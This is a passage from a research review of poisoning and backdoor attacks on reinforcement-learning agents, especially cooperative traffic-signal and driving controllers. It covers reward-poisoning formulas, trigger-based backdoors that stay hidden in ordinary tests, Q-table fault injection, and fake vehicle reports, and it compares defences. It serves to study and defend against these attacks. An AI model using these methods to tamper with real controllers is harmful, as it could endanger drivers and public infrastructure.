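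Another attacker might change only actions, leaving rewards and observations alone. In *Model and Method* (Wu et al., 2022), the attacker interferes with how agents choose actions during training, but the changes are small enough to look like ordinary exploration to teammates. The learners can adapt to the poisoned experience, but the attack still significantly reduced their performance.

The 2024 driving study simulated 20 cars at a bottleneck, 30 at an intersection and 40 at a roundabout. The attacker controlled one car and could not see the others' policies or change their rewards. Whenever that car detected more than four neighbours within 10 metres, it did the opposite of their average action, drove like a disruptive human or acted at random. The other cars kept learning throughout.

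The results depended heavily on the learning method. The worst case was CoPO, which adjusts how much each car values its neighbours' rewards. At the bottleneck, disruptive driving cut the share of CoPO cars that reached their destination by about 97%. With MFPO, which takes account of neighbours' average behaviour, the opposite-action attack reduced success at the intersection by 29%, but the other two attacks had little effect. With a version of independent PPO that also counts neighbours' rewards, disruptive driving at the intersection did not lower the success rate, which was 70% with the attack and 66% without it.

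The study concludes that agents become more vulnerable as they become more sensitive to their neighbours. The results are consistent with this but do not test it, because the researchers left out ordinary independent PPO, expecting the attack not to affect it. That expectation is doubtful, since a car that ignores its neighbours' rewards can still crash into them. The success rates also appear to come from training runs in which the attacker was still driving. Some of the 97% loss may therefore come from the attacker blocking or hitting other cars, rather than from lasting damage to what they learned. Removing the attacker and retesting the other cars with their policies frozen would separate the two effects.

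Theory also suggests that this route is unreliable. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that an attacker who controls only a peer's behaviour can't always impose a target policy on the learner, and that even determining whether this is possible is computationally hard. The study left teams of more than two agents as an open problem. It suggests that conflicts between the agents' goals might make the attack easier in these larger teams, but signals that share one objective would have no such conflicts.

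### Poisoning averaged updates

In federated learning, the false rewards stay with the compromised agent, but they affect the other agents because the agents' weight changes are averaged. Suppose each honest agent would raise the network weight that favours a certain phase by 0.1, and a poisoned agent would lower it by 0.35. With three honest agents, the average change is (3 × 0.1 − 0.35) ÷ 4 = −0.0125, so the weight falls despite the honest majority. With four honest agents, the average change is (4 × 0.1 − 0.35) ÷ 5 = +0.01, so the weight rises.

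Ma, Etesami and Rathi, in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, measured when one agent's poisoned rewards outweigh the other agents' true ones. Each agent trained on its own copy of the same task, such as balancing a pole or making a robot walk, and a server averaged their networks in each of 200 rounds. The attacker changed one agent's rewards within a budget of 1 per update. The other agents kept learning from true rewards, but they began every round from the poisoned average.

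The attacker could spoil teams of up to three or four agents, depending on the task. In the pole-balancing task with a basic policy-gradient method, the attack worked on teams of four but not five. With a budget of 100, one poisoned agent could affect a team of 100. When Ma, Etesami and Rathi poisoned several agents, teams with about the same share of poisoned agents suffered about the same damage.

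For PPO, the attacker trains a private critic on the true rewards and uses it to choose false ones. It also trains a public critic on the false rewards and sends that one to the server. This requires control of the agent's training program, so an attacker who can only forge vehicle reports couldn't do it. The attack did much more harm than random reward changes, but those were a weak comparison because they shifted every reward in the same direction, by between 0 and 1, which barely affects which action looks best.

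The agents worked on separate copies of the task, so the experiment isolates the effect of averaging. Real junctions would also affect each other through traffic, which could add to the harm. These results are from 2024, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, from May 2026, still cites them as its example of poisoning in federated reinforcement learning.

### Does a larger team resist better?

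Averaging provides the clearest measured evidence that larger teams are safer. With the attack budget fixed, one poisoned agent lost its influence as the team grew from four to five. This is consistent with a theorem by Ma, Etesami and Rathi, in which the largest reward change guaranteed to cause harm shrinks in proportion to the number of agents. But this protection depends on the budget, and an attacker who can edit the reward code can easily make changes a hundred times larger.

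A larger team is no better protected when the attacker can change the team reward. Guo and colleagues' attack left both the five-unit and the eleven-unit teams without a win. The larger team clearly gained no useful resistance, although a score of zero can hide differences in how badly each team was damaged.

If the attacker can falsify only one junction's contribution to a team reward averaged over sixteen junctions, changing that local reward by 0.6 moves the team reward by only 0.0375. But averaging also divides the true effect of that junction's own decisions by sixteen. If its better phase truly earns 0.1 more, the team reward differs by only 0.00625, so the false change is still six times as large. For the other fifteen junctions, the false change is mostly noise, unless it happens to coincide with particular actions of theirs. Dilution should therefore protect them better than the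 compromised junction, though the experiments above did not test this.

Later theory confirms that one poisoned agent can shift a whole group. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that each pursue their own payoff and choose from a continuous range of actions. The attacker falsifies one agent's payoffs so that the agent settles a fixed distance from its best action. The other agents adjust in response, which moves the group to a new stable point. The false payoffs match the true ones at that point, so the attacker has less and less to change as the group approaches it.

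Yao and colleagues also found that algorithms that settle faster are easier to poison. They analysed two algorithms over T rounds of training. The total change needed grows at most in proportion to T^(5/6) for the faster one and T^(8/9) for the slower one. If training lasts a hundred times longer, these limits rise about 46-fold and 60-fold.

In their examples, the guaranteed effect shrinks as the group grows. Among firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, going from four firms to sixteen cuts it to about a quarter. In a contest where players spend effort to win a prize, the same increase cuts it to about a thirty-second. These are minimums, so the actual effect could be larger. The proof would cover a team with a common reward only if that reward were a smooth, strongly concave function of continuous actions, which rules out signals that choose between separate phases.

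This is compatible with the worst-case result of Wu and colleagues, in which the required change grows exponentially with the number of agents, because the two attackers have different goals. Wu and colleagues' attacker dictates what every agent does, while Yao and colleagues' attacker only has to move the group away from where it would have settled, which can be easy even when a large team is hard to control.

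Redundancy may also help a team resist poisoning, because healthy agents might do a damaged agent's work. Other units in a battle team can replace one that stops fighting, but no other traffic signal can give a junction's side street a green light. Neighbouring signals could at most send fewer cars towards it. The driving study doesn't show how much redundancy helps. Its largest reported loss was in its smallest group, at the bottleneck, but the road was also narrowest there, so group size may not explain the loss.

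More junctions also give an attacker more places to enter. Suppose each junction independently has a 2% chance of being compromised. Going from four junctions to sixteen reduces each one's weight in the average from 25% to about 6%, but raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 8% to 28%. In Ma, Etesami and Rathi's tests, the damage depended on the share of junctions compromised. The expected share stays at 2% as the network grows, so a larger network would suffer smaller attacks more often.

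## Can a poisoned controller behave normally until a trigger appears?

In simulation, it can. Most of the attacks described so far made agents perform worse all the time, so an ordinary test would reveal the damage. A controller with a backdoor can pass that test because the implanted behaviour stays dormant until its trigger appears.

Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, state the attacker's two goals formally:

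- π(s + δ) = a†, in every targeted state s
- expected return of π = expected return of the best policy, when no trigger appears

Here π is the backdoored policy, δ is the trigger added to what the agent observes, and a† is the action the attacker wants. In practice, researchers such as Rathbun and colleagues accept a backdoored policy that performs about as well as an unpoisoned one when the trigger is absent.

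### How rewards can teach both behaviours

At a junction with the reward used earlier, (fall in waiting time ÷ 200) + (fall in queue ÷ 40), 20 cars are approaching a green light on the main road. One car, the attacker's, has waited 40 seconds on the side street. If the agent switches the green to the side street, that car leaves, but the 20 others stop and have each waited 10 seconds by the next decision. Combined waiting time rises from 40 to 200 seconds and the queue from 1 to 20, so the true reward is −0.8 − 0.475 = −1.275. If the agent keeps the main road green, the attacker's car waits 10 seconds longer and the true reward is −0.05.

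Now suppose that whenever the attacker's car drives in a special way, the reward counts only that car. The reward for switching is then 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225, and the reward for holding is still −0.05.

| | Reward without the trigger | Reward with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold the main road's green** | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| **Switch to the side street** | −1.275 | 0.225 |

Although only one of the four rewards in these records is false, an agent that learns from them keeps the light green in ordinary traffic and switches it for the attacker.

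The agent can learn this only if it can observe the trigger. If it can't, it treats the cases with and without the trigger as the same state and learns from their average reward. With the trigger in 5% of records, the average reward for switching is 0.95 × −1.275 + 0.05 × 0.225 = −1.2, so the agent holds the green every time.

A neural network controller is also harder to backdoor because it uses the same weights for triggered and ordinary states. False rewards that are too weak may not implant the backdoor, but strong ones can spoil ordinary behaviour. *UNIDOOR* (2025) treats ordinary and triggered behaviour as separate objectives that one agent must learn to meet together, and finds that the balance between them depends on the size of the false reward and on the task.

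### Why an ordinary test can miss it

Testing average travel time without the trigger measures only the first column of the table. If the backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour intact, the average will match a clean controller's no matter how long the test runs.

A test is unlikely to include a rare trigger by chance. If ordinary traffic produced the pattern once in 1,000 hours on average, 100 hours of testing would have about a 10% chance of including it. Even then, the backdoor might delay too few drivers to change the network average much.

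Cui and colleagues proved that a policy meeting both goals exists if triggered states never occur naturally and each targeted state has a single best action. A coloured patch on a game screen satisfies the first condition, but a driving pattern generally doesn't, because an ordinary driver might produce it by accident. Each accidental activation reduces clean performance. A rarer pattern would avoid this problem but might look stranger in the training data.

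### How little tampering is enough?

In an early study, *BadRL*, Cui and colleagues attacked agents that were learning four Atari games by altering only 0.002–0.003% of training steps. They chose steps where the attacker's target action would most reduce the agent's future reward. When the trigger appeared in testing, the agents took the target action every time, and their scores fell by 76–100%. Without the trigger, their scores were 94–100% of those of normally trained agents.

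Kwesiga and colleagues used 5,000 simulated hours for training. If a signal made a decision every ten seconds over that time, 0.003% would be 54 of 1.8 million decisions. But the attacker had more power than that percentage suggests, because at each poisoned step it could change the screen, the agent's action and the reward. The attack worked less well when the attacker could not change actions. The attacker also needed a simulator of the game to estimate which moments mattered most.

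Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, changed only rewards during training and tried to keep the changes small. Their target policy π† copies a normally trained agent in ordinary states and takes a harmful action in triggered ones. The attacker looks for reward changes Δ that solve this problem:

minimise ½ΣΔ(s, a)², subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε

The constraint applies to every state and every action other than the target, and Q includes the false rewards. The problem has the same form as the one Ma, Sun and colleagues studied for logged data, but squaring the changes penalizes one large change more than several small ones with the same total. Suppose a good action earns 1 and a harmful one earns 0, and the attacker wants the harmful one to lead by 0.5. Changing one reward by 1.5 adds 2.25 to the sum of squares, while changing both by 0.75 adds only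 1.125. The attacker can spread the change further by altering rewards in later states, because Q includes future rewards.

Exact solutions are impractical in large environments, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty and trained neural networks to approximate the changes. They tested single agents on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and on Hopper and Walker2D, in which simulated robots move on one and two legs. The trigger was an unusual cart position or body angle. These are the changes in total reward relative to a normally trained agent, for four of the six margins they tried:

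| Margin ε | CartPole: no trigger / trigger | Hopper: no trigger / trigger | Walker2D: no trigger / trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.7% / −4.7% | −22.6% / −72.1% | −9.0% / −63.8% |
| 0.25 | −1.9% / −22.0% | −6.7% / −85.0% | −4.6% / −71.3% |
| 0.5 | −2.3% / −25.7% | −2.2% / −82.3% | −25.6% / −84.9% |
| 4.0 | −0.6% / −70.7% | −19.4% / −78.5% | −23.9% / −89.2% |

The attack works, but its stealth depends on the margin. The study's main results are for Hopper at a margin of 0.5 and Walker2D at 0.25. At 0.5, the Walker2D controller lost a quarter of its normal performance, which a routine test would probably catch. An attacker would therefore have to tune the margin for each task.

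Zhang and colleagues also compared their reward changes on CartPole with those of three simpler attacks, all of which also implanted a backdoor. Across all states, the new attack's changes were only about 10% smaller than those of the next best attack, which penalised every non-target action by a fixed amount. In triggered states, they were 59% smaller. Most of the gain in stealth therefore came from moving the changes into ordinary states, where they are less conspicuous.

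The attacker does not need to know the learning algorithm, but must be able to rewrite rewards in the agent's stored records. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this access is not always realistic. They also describe the attacker as having no prior knowledge of the environment, but the attack starts from a normally trained policy, which the attacker must first obtain or train.

### One backdoored agent in a team

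A backdoor in one agent can defeat a whole team even if the other agents are clean. Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a StarCraft benchmark in which eight units fight eight enemies. They retrained one agent from a trained team to add the backdoor and left the other seven unchanged. The trigger was a short sequence of movements by an enemy unit near the backdoored agent. The agents' networks have memory, so they can recognise a sequence that no single observation reveals.

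Yu and colleagues inserted the trigger in 5% of training episodes. For 20 steps after it appeared, they replaced the agent's reward with:

½ × (highest reward + lowest reward − true reward) + ½ × disruption

The first part reverses the team reward but keeps it within its normal range. If rewards run from −1 to 1, a reward of 0.3 becomes −0.3. The disruption part measures how many teammates choose a different next action because of what the backdoored agent just did. To calculate it, the attacker has to rewind the simulator and replay the same moment with a different action, which is impossible on a real street.

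The attack was tested on QMIX and VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' values to get the team value. Success was measured by the relative fall in the team's win rate, not by the share of decisions that matched the attacker's choice. The success rate was 91.6% on VDN and 90.7% on QMIX, with clean-performance variances of 3.7% and 3.9%. The VDN team originally won 95.6% of battles. With the backdoor, it won about 92% when the trigger was absent and 8% when it was present.

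After the trigger appeared, the backdoored unit left the fight but stayed within its teammates' sight. Some teammates moved out of position or stopped attacking, and the team no longer concentrated its fire on one enemy at a time. The damage spread during deployment, through the teammates' observations, rather than during training as in the earlier examples of poisoned teams. An inspection of the teammates' policies and training records would therefore find no tampering.

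Most of the attack's success came from the reversed reward, which alone achieved success rates of 79.1% against VDN and 69.0% against QMIX. The disruption reward alone achieved 13.2% and 11.2%. Yu and colleagues did not compare the result with a team in which one unit simply withdrew, so some of the losses may come from fighting with seven units instead of eight, and not from misleading the others.

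In *BLAST*, the 2025 extension of this work, Fang and colleagues replaced the reversed reward with a more specific one. The attacker searches recorded play for the moment with the lowest team reward, then rewards the backdoored agent for bringing its teammates closer to what they observed just after it. In traffic, the equivalent would be to reward a signal for pushing its neighbours towards the worst jam on record. Fang and colleagues also added MAPPO, two more StarCraft maps and a pursuit game. The StarCraft win rates were:

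| Team | Algorithm | Clean team | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| 8 units | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| 8 units | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| 5 units | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
| 5 units | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 units | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |
| 3 units | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 3 units | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
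| 3 units | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |

On the eight-unit map, success against VDN rose from 91.6% to 96.7%. With the new attack, clean-performance variance for VDN fell from 3.7% to 2.0%, measured by win rates in both studies. *BLAST* also reports a variance of 1.6%, but this is based on episode rewards and so isn't comparable with the 2024 study's 3.7%.

MAPPO resisted the attack best, although it still lost more than four battles in five when the trigger appeared. Its performance without the trigger also fell the most on every map. The trigger cut total reward by 70–88% in the three-unit team but by only 41–51% in the larger teams. This may be because one agent is a third of the smallest team and only an eighth of the largest, though the maps also differed in other ways.

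The effects can outlast the triggered behaviour. In the pursuit game, where eight agents try to surround ten evaders, most agents' rewards did not recover quickly after the attack period. The backdoored agent had drawn its teammates into bad positions, and they needed time to return. A delay between the trigger and the damage also makes a backdoor harder to detect. BIRD, a detector built for reinforcement learning, caught only two of the nine StarCraft backdoors.

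### Traffic signals and vehicles

The table of four rewards above illustrates the signal backdoor that favours the attacker's vehicle, from *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems*. The abstract gives no figures for the backdoor's effect on normal operation. It describes the attack at one intersection and doesn't mention cooperating controllers, so it isn't evidence that a backdoor at one signal can disrupt a network.

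*Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) describes a different kind of controller in much more detail. The study used SUMO to simulate a circular road 230 metres long. When humans drive every vehicle on such a road, small differences in speed grow into waves of stopping and starting. One vehicle with a learned controller can smooth these out, and did so in about 50 seconds in the study's test. No other vehicle learned; the rest followed a standard model of human driving.

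The trigger was a combination of the learned vehicle's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. An attacker driving the car ahead could produce it by slowing down. In one version of the attack, the learned vehicle then braked hard and sped up again. Within about 25 seconds, stop-and-go waves returned and some vehicles stopped completely. In another version, intended for insurance fraud, the learned vehicle accelerated into the attacker's car in all 20 test runs. A clean controller tested in the same situation braked in time.

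Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, 0.2% less than the clean controller's 469.2, so a test of traffic flow would not have revealed the backdoor.

*Stop-and-Go* is an example of training-time tampering without reward poisoning. Wang and colleagues retrained a finished controller on 80,000 genuine examples of what to do in each situation and 800 malicious ones. They did not alter any rewards, so inspecting the reward records would not expose this backdoor.

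Later driving studies also use other vehicles' behaviour as the trigger. *Don’t Watch Me* (2022) reports a success rate above 98.5% with less than 3.1% variation in performance. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the paths of one or more nearby vehicles and tests five driving agents trained on logged data. To prevent accidental activation, its training data also includes similar paths that should not activate the backdoor, so a tester who came close to the trigger might see nothing unusual.

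### Are the triggers and the access realistic?

Driving patterns are more plausible triggers than altered pixels because the attacker needs no access to the controller's sensors after deployment. Wang and colleagues also chose speeds and gaps within the range of their genuine data. However, an ordinary driver who brakes at the wrong moment might produce the same combination, and their ring road had far less variety than a real road.

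Traffic signal controllers are harder to trigger through one car's movements than learned vehicles are. A learned vehicle in *Stop-and-Go* observes the speed and position of the car in front, but many signal controllers receive only the number of vehicles in each lane. One car driving oddly changes that count by at most one, so the controller may not be able to tell it from any other car. A controller that receives individual positions and speeds from connected vehicles could tell them apart, but it would also need memory or a record of recent observations to recognise a sequence of movements.

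The attacker also can't control the rest of the traffic. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) notes that, with robots too, a real attacker can manipulate only part of what an agent observes. Its backdoor worked with a printed trigger on a physical TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. That is better evidence of practicality than a result in a game, but the attack depends on a camera seeing the printed pattern, which a lane counter can't do.

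Access to training is the larger obstacle. Yu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could be one of several participants who each supply an agent, or a contractor that trains agents for someone else. Both could apply to a city that buys controllers from outside suppliers. If the junctions share one neural network, as in MPLight, a contractor who implanted a backdoor in it would affect every junction. An outsider who can only send false vehicle reports would find it much harder to control the rewards this precisely.

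Protecting the training process would not rule out a backdoor either. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes an attack, InfrectroRL, that edits the parameters of a trained policy and needs no training data. A city would therefore also have to verify that the policy it installs is the same one that training produced.

An attacker who only wants green lights may have an easier option than a backdoor, since the colluding drivers that Qu, Tang and Ma simulated got them just by exaggerating their numbers. A backdoor would be more useful to an attacker who can reach the controller before deployment but can't forge vehicle reports afterwards.

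## What have tampering experiments on traffic signals shown?

Researchers have attacked simulated traffic signals by changing rewards, stored values and vehicle reports. Small changes caused severe congestion, but in most of the experiments the controllers had already finished training.

### Attacks on rewards and observations

The closest match to reward poisoning is *Promoting or Hindering* (2024), in which Ren and colleagues attacked learned signal control through its rewards. It is the only one of the seven earlier signal attacks compared by Saleh and colleagues that changes rewards. They classify it as requiring access to several nodes and information about traffic beyond a single approach, but not the controller's weights. Like any false reward, the attack can change a policy only while the policy is still learning.

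Ren and colleagues' other attack, in *Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold Against MARL-Based Traffic Signal Control System* (2024), falsifies what the controllers of several intersections observe rather than their rewards. The attacker has no access to the controllers' policies. The number of attacks is limited to keep them inconspicuous, so the attacker saves them for critical states, selected with a threshold that changes over time. Suppose an attacker can falsify the observations behind 36 of the 360 decisions a signal makes in an hour. If a wrong phase lowers the reward by 0.01 when the roads are nearly empty and by 0.5 when a long queue is waiting, the 36 attacks could lower the total reward by as little as 0.36 or as much as 18. In SUMO, the attack significantly reduced the controllers' performance.

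The same study proposes a defence that trains the controllers on some falsified observations. The trainer seeks the policy with the highest discounted reward despite these observations, while altering as few training samples as possible. The abstract reports no result for this defence. It might help against false vehicle counts, but it is poorly suited to reward poisoning, because a policy that maximises recorded rewards under attack is only useful if those rewards are true.

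### One wrong value in a signal that keeps learning

The clearest evidence of lasting damage comes from the hardware-fault study by Slooff and colleagues. Their Q-learning agent ran on a real microcontroller, while SUMO simulated a four-way intersection on a separate computer. The agent distinguished 256 queue states and chose between two phases, so its Q-table held 512 values. It started with a trained table and kept learning, choosing a phase every five seconds and receiving a reward based on the change in waiting time.

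The attacker briefly disturbed the power supply while the chip was updating the table. Many of the resulting errors were small, but some updates produced infinity, which computer arithmetic treats as a special value. Slooff and colleagues repeated the disturbance until one infinite value appeared in the table, then stopped and let the agent continue learning.

After the fault, accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, and the average number of stopped vehicles rose from 7 to 35. Dividing waiting time by stopped vehicles suggests an average wait of about 19 seconds per stopped vehicle before the fault and more than nine minutes after it. The controller did not recover during the 100-episode run, which simulated about 23 days of traffic. All three repeats gave similar results.

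The damage persisted because of how Q-learning updates its values. With the study's settings, the rule is:

Q(s, a) ← 0.9 × Q(s, a) + 0.1 × (r + 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′))

An infinite Q(s, a) stays infinite when multiplied by 0.9, so no finite reward can bring it down. But a finite value that is 100 too high would be about 10 too high after 22 updates, provided the values of the following states were correct.

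The infinite value also spreads backwards. Suppose a decision with a value of 2 earns −0.35 and leads to the state with the infinite value. The maximum selects infinity, so the update is:

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−0.35 + 0.99 × ∞) = ∞

The agent now assigns infinite value to the earlier decision too, and will repeat it whenever it returns to that state, unless it is exploring. It explores at random in 5% of decisions, and half of those choices pick the phase it already prefers. If it preferred the same phase in every state it visited, the other road would get five seconds of green about once every 200 seconds.

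Within 200 updates, the infinity had spread to about 13 of the 512 values, and it eventually reached about 20, or just under 4% of the table. It spread no further because the gridlocked junction kept returning to the same few states, and Q-learning updates values only for the states it visits. The share of corrupted values is a poor measure of the damage because these were the values the controller used most.

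The same attack failed when the policy was frozen. Slooff and colleagues disturbed the choice of phase 4,520 times in each of two states but never changed it. Almost every attempt crashed the device, which an operator would notice. The researchers suggest the frozen controller was hard to manipulate because choosing between two phases takes only one comparison. Similar faults did change the action in a grid game with four actions, so a controller with eight phases might be easier to manipulate.

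### Why this was not reward poisoning

In that grid game, the agent looked up its own rewards, which were 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Disturbing the power supply during the lookup most often produced a reward of about 2.12. The traffic experiment could not test this attack because the computer running SUMO calculated the reward and sent it to the device. The 148-fold increase is therefore evidence about tampering with stored values. A street controller that calculated rewards from its own detectors might be vulnerable to both attacks.

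Under the update rule, a false reward could have the same effect. If a program accepted a single infinite reward, the updated value would become infinite and the error would spread in the same way. Someone who could edit the rewards could therefore do this without opening the roadside cabinet.

Slooff and colleagues suggest rejecting infinite values and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation) before they enter the table, though they did not test this check. It would have stopped the 148-fold attack unless another fault disabled the check, but it would let finite errors through.

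How well an agent recovers from finite errors may depend on how it stores what it has learned. In the grid game, Slooff and colleagues also inserted wrong weights into simpler learners that calculate values from a list of features. When each weight affected only one action in one state, the agent recovered from all 23 finite errors that had changed its policy. When states shared weights, it recovered from 26 of 56 such errors in one test and 35 of 48 in another, within a limit of 600 episodes. The tests used different maps and learning rates, so weight sharing may not explain the difference. If it does, the result matters for traffic because most learned signal controllers use neural networks, which share weights between states. In a small DQN, a single disturbance during training could turn all 340 weights into NaN.

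### What triple redundancy corrected

As a defence, Slooff and colleagues stored three copies of the table. After each update, the program compared the three copies of the value it had just changed and restored the majority value. It also took a majority vote when choosing a phase.

The attack corrupted the table in 72 of 200 attacked updates of the protected traffic controller, and the vote repaired the damage every time. In the other 128 cases, the device stopped. The attacker could therefore still disable the signal, but could no longer leave a wrong value in the table unnoticed. The defence was slightly less reliable in the grid game, where 58 of 21,150 attacked training runs ended with a changed table.

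The traffic test doesn't directly show that the defence stops the attack that caused the gridlock, because the program did not record whether any of the 72 faults were infinite. Slooff and colleagues also did not attack the voting code, attack more than one copy at a time, or measure traffic under attack.

The main limitation of triple redundancy against reward poisoning is that all three copies learn from the same reward. In the earlier sign-flip example, a false reward of −0.3 lowered a value from 1 to 0.96. All three copies would store 0.96, so voting among them would not correct the error.

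### False reports to a frozen policy

An October 2026 study by Saleh and colleagues examined what can happen when an attacker deceives a controller with fake reports, without changing what it has learned. They trained a PPO controller for a Cologne junction in the RESCO benchmark, then froze its policy. Every ten seconds, the controller received the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time for each of eight lanes and chose one of eight signal phases.

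The attacker could add false vehicles to the two lanes of one approach. It could see that approach's reports and the current phase, but not the other approaches or the controller's weights. After watching two episodes of normal traffic, it trained a neural network to imitate the controller. The network predicted the chosen phase correctly 79% of the time, and the attacker used it to find false queue lengths that would change the controller's decision.

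Average waiting time rose from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds with up to ten false vehicles per lane, and to 27.2 seconds with up to twenty. These main results come from an unusually vulnerable controller, but the attack also worked on others. When Saleh and colleagues attacked five other controllers they had trained independently, ten false vehicles per lane raised the average from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and the worst of the five reached 13.3 seconds.

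As long as the attacker could only add false vehicles on one approach, average waiting stayed below the 38.9 seconds of a fixed timetable, but the average hides who pays for the attack. With ten false vehicles per lane, waiting on the attacker's approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other three it rose from 3.2 to 14.8. (These figures cover only vehicles in the eight controlled lanes, so both can be lower than the network average.)

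The controller gave the attacker's approach 66% of the green time, up from 46%. It also changed phase less often and lost less time to yellow lights, so it would have looked more efficient by either measure.

### A simple lie works as well as a learned one

Saleh and colleagues also tested other ways of choosing the false queue lengths:

| Method | Share of decisions attacked | Average wait, 10 false vehicles per lane | Average wait, 20 false vehicles per lane |
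|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the controller | 77% | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Alter the most influential inputs | 76% | 15.2 s | 27.7 s |
| Attack only at critical moments | 4% | 5.2 s | 5.3 s |
| Always report the maximum | 100% | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Add a random number | 100% | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |

Always reporting the maximum did at least as much damage as imitating the controller, and required no knowledge of it. This makes sense because the attacker could only add vehicles, and the best attack was usually to add as many as possible. Full access to the controller's weights barely helped either. In a separate test with ten false vehicles per lane, it raised average waiting to 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for the imitation. The average reached 56.4 seconds only when the attacker could also raise or lower every input on every approach, which a roadside attacker couldn't do. Keeping the controller's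 design secret would therefore provide little protection, and limiting how many false vehicles a junction accepts would help more.

The colluding drivers that Qu and colleagues simulated likewise got most of the benefit by always claiming to be ten vehicles. A study that trains an attacker should therefore compare it with one that follows this simple rule. Li and colleagues trained their attacker by reinforcement learning, and the 62.5% rise in delay alone isn't enough to determine how much the training contributed.

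The method of altering the most influential inputs comes from a 2025 attack by Liu, Yu, Su and Ma, which injects false vehicle trajectories into a network of signals. Their attacker also uses a stand-in for the real controller and doesn't need the real controller's weights. Saleh and colleagues borrowed only the rule for choosing false data and applied it at one junction. Their result shows that the rule can work against a single controller, but not how the damage would spread through a network.

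The critical-moments method, based on Ren and colleagues' attack on observations, had no measurable effect. Saleh and colleagues' version attacked only when the imitation rated the phases almost equally, which rarely happened because the controller was well trained. The original attack adjusts its threshold and targets several signals, so this was not a full test of it. Still, the result shows that an attacker can waste a small number of attacks by misjudging which moments matter.

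### What if the deceived controller had kept learning?

Saleh and colleagues used a frozen policy, so their results can't show whether further learning would have made the attack more or less harmful. Further learning might have reduced the damage at first. If the attacker always added ten vehicles to a lane's reported count, this controller's reward would stay accurate, so a controller that kept learning could discover that a reported queue of 18 behaves like a real queue of 8.

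The danger would come when the attack stopped, because the controller would then treat a true report of 8 as an empty lane. Drivers on that approach could wait too long until the controller relearned what the reports meant. This particular harm can't occur with a frozen policy.

### How the experiments compare

Four of the experiments illustrate how much the evidence varies:

| Study | What the attacker changed | Did the signals keep learning? | Signals | Attacker's access | Effect |
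|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slooff and colleagues | One stored value | Yes | 1 | The device itself | Accumulated waiting rose about 148-fold |
| Saleh and colleagues | Vehicle counts | No | 1 | Reports from one approach | Average waiting rose from 5.3 to 15.4 s |
| Qu and colleagues | Vehicle counts | No | A network in Monaco | 30 colluding vehicles | Other drivers' average waiting rose from 25.3 to 40.9 s |
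| Al Mallah and colleagues | Vehicle counts | No | 3 | A vehicle's radio unit | Mean waiting rose by about 98 s |

These effects are not directly comparable. The 148-fold increase is in a total, which grows both when more vehicles stop and when each waits longer, while the other studies report averages. The studies also used different roads and traffic. The figures therefore don't show that corrupting a stored value is about fifty times as harmful as sending false reports.

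None of these four experiments changed rewards, and learning continued in only one, which involved a single signal. The four-intersection simulation that CCAT describes also concerns false traffic data, and *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* covers one intersection. Ren and colleagues' reward attack is closest to the central question, but one study is very little evidence on how poisoned rewards affect many signals that learn together.

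Results from single signals don't simply scale up to a network, because the effect there would depend on what the controllers share. If each junction had its own table, the infinite value would stay at one junction, although queues there could still block the neighbouring junctions. If a server averaged the weights of sixteen controllers, one infinite weight would make the average infinite, and the server would send that average to every junction in the next round. Adding more controllers, which normally reduces each one's influence on the average, would offer no protection.

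## Can learners tolerate corrupted rewards and data?

Learners can tolerate limited corruption of their rewards and data. Every defence assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with some part of the system, such as most of the sensors or most of the training data, and it can fail badly if that assumption is wrong. Most of the evidence concerns single learners, and much of it consists of proofs rather than experiments.

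### When most measurements are honest

A junction could measure the same reward in several ways. Suppose a pavement detector, a camera and the vehicles' radio reports give 0.30, 0.28 and −0.30 for one decision, and the radio value is false. The mean is 0.093, less than a third of the true reward, while the median is 0.28. If the false value were −30, the mean would fall to about −9.8 and the median would still be 0.28. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* that a single outlier can move a mean by any amount. An attacker who controls one of three sources can only move the median between the two honest values.

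The median fails once the attacker controls two of the three sources. If each source independently has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least two being compromised is only about 0.12%. But sources often share a weak point. Three programs that count vehicles from the same radio messages would all include the same 24 phantom vehicles and report −0.30, so the chance of a false median would be 2% again. A median also can't help if someone edits the reward after the program calculates it, just as voting among three copies of a Q-table can't correct a false reward that all three learned from.

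### When false rewards look unusual

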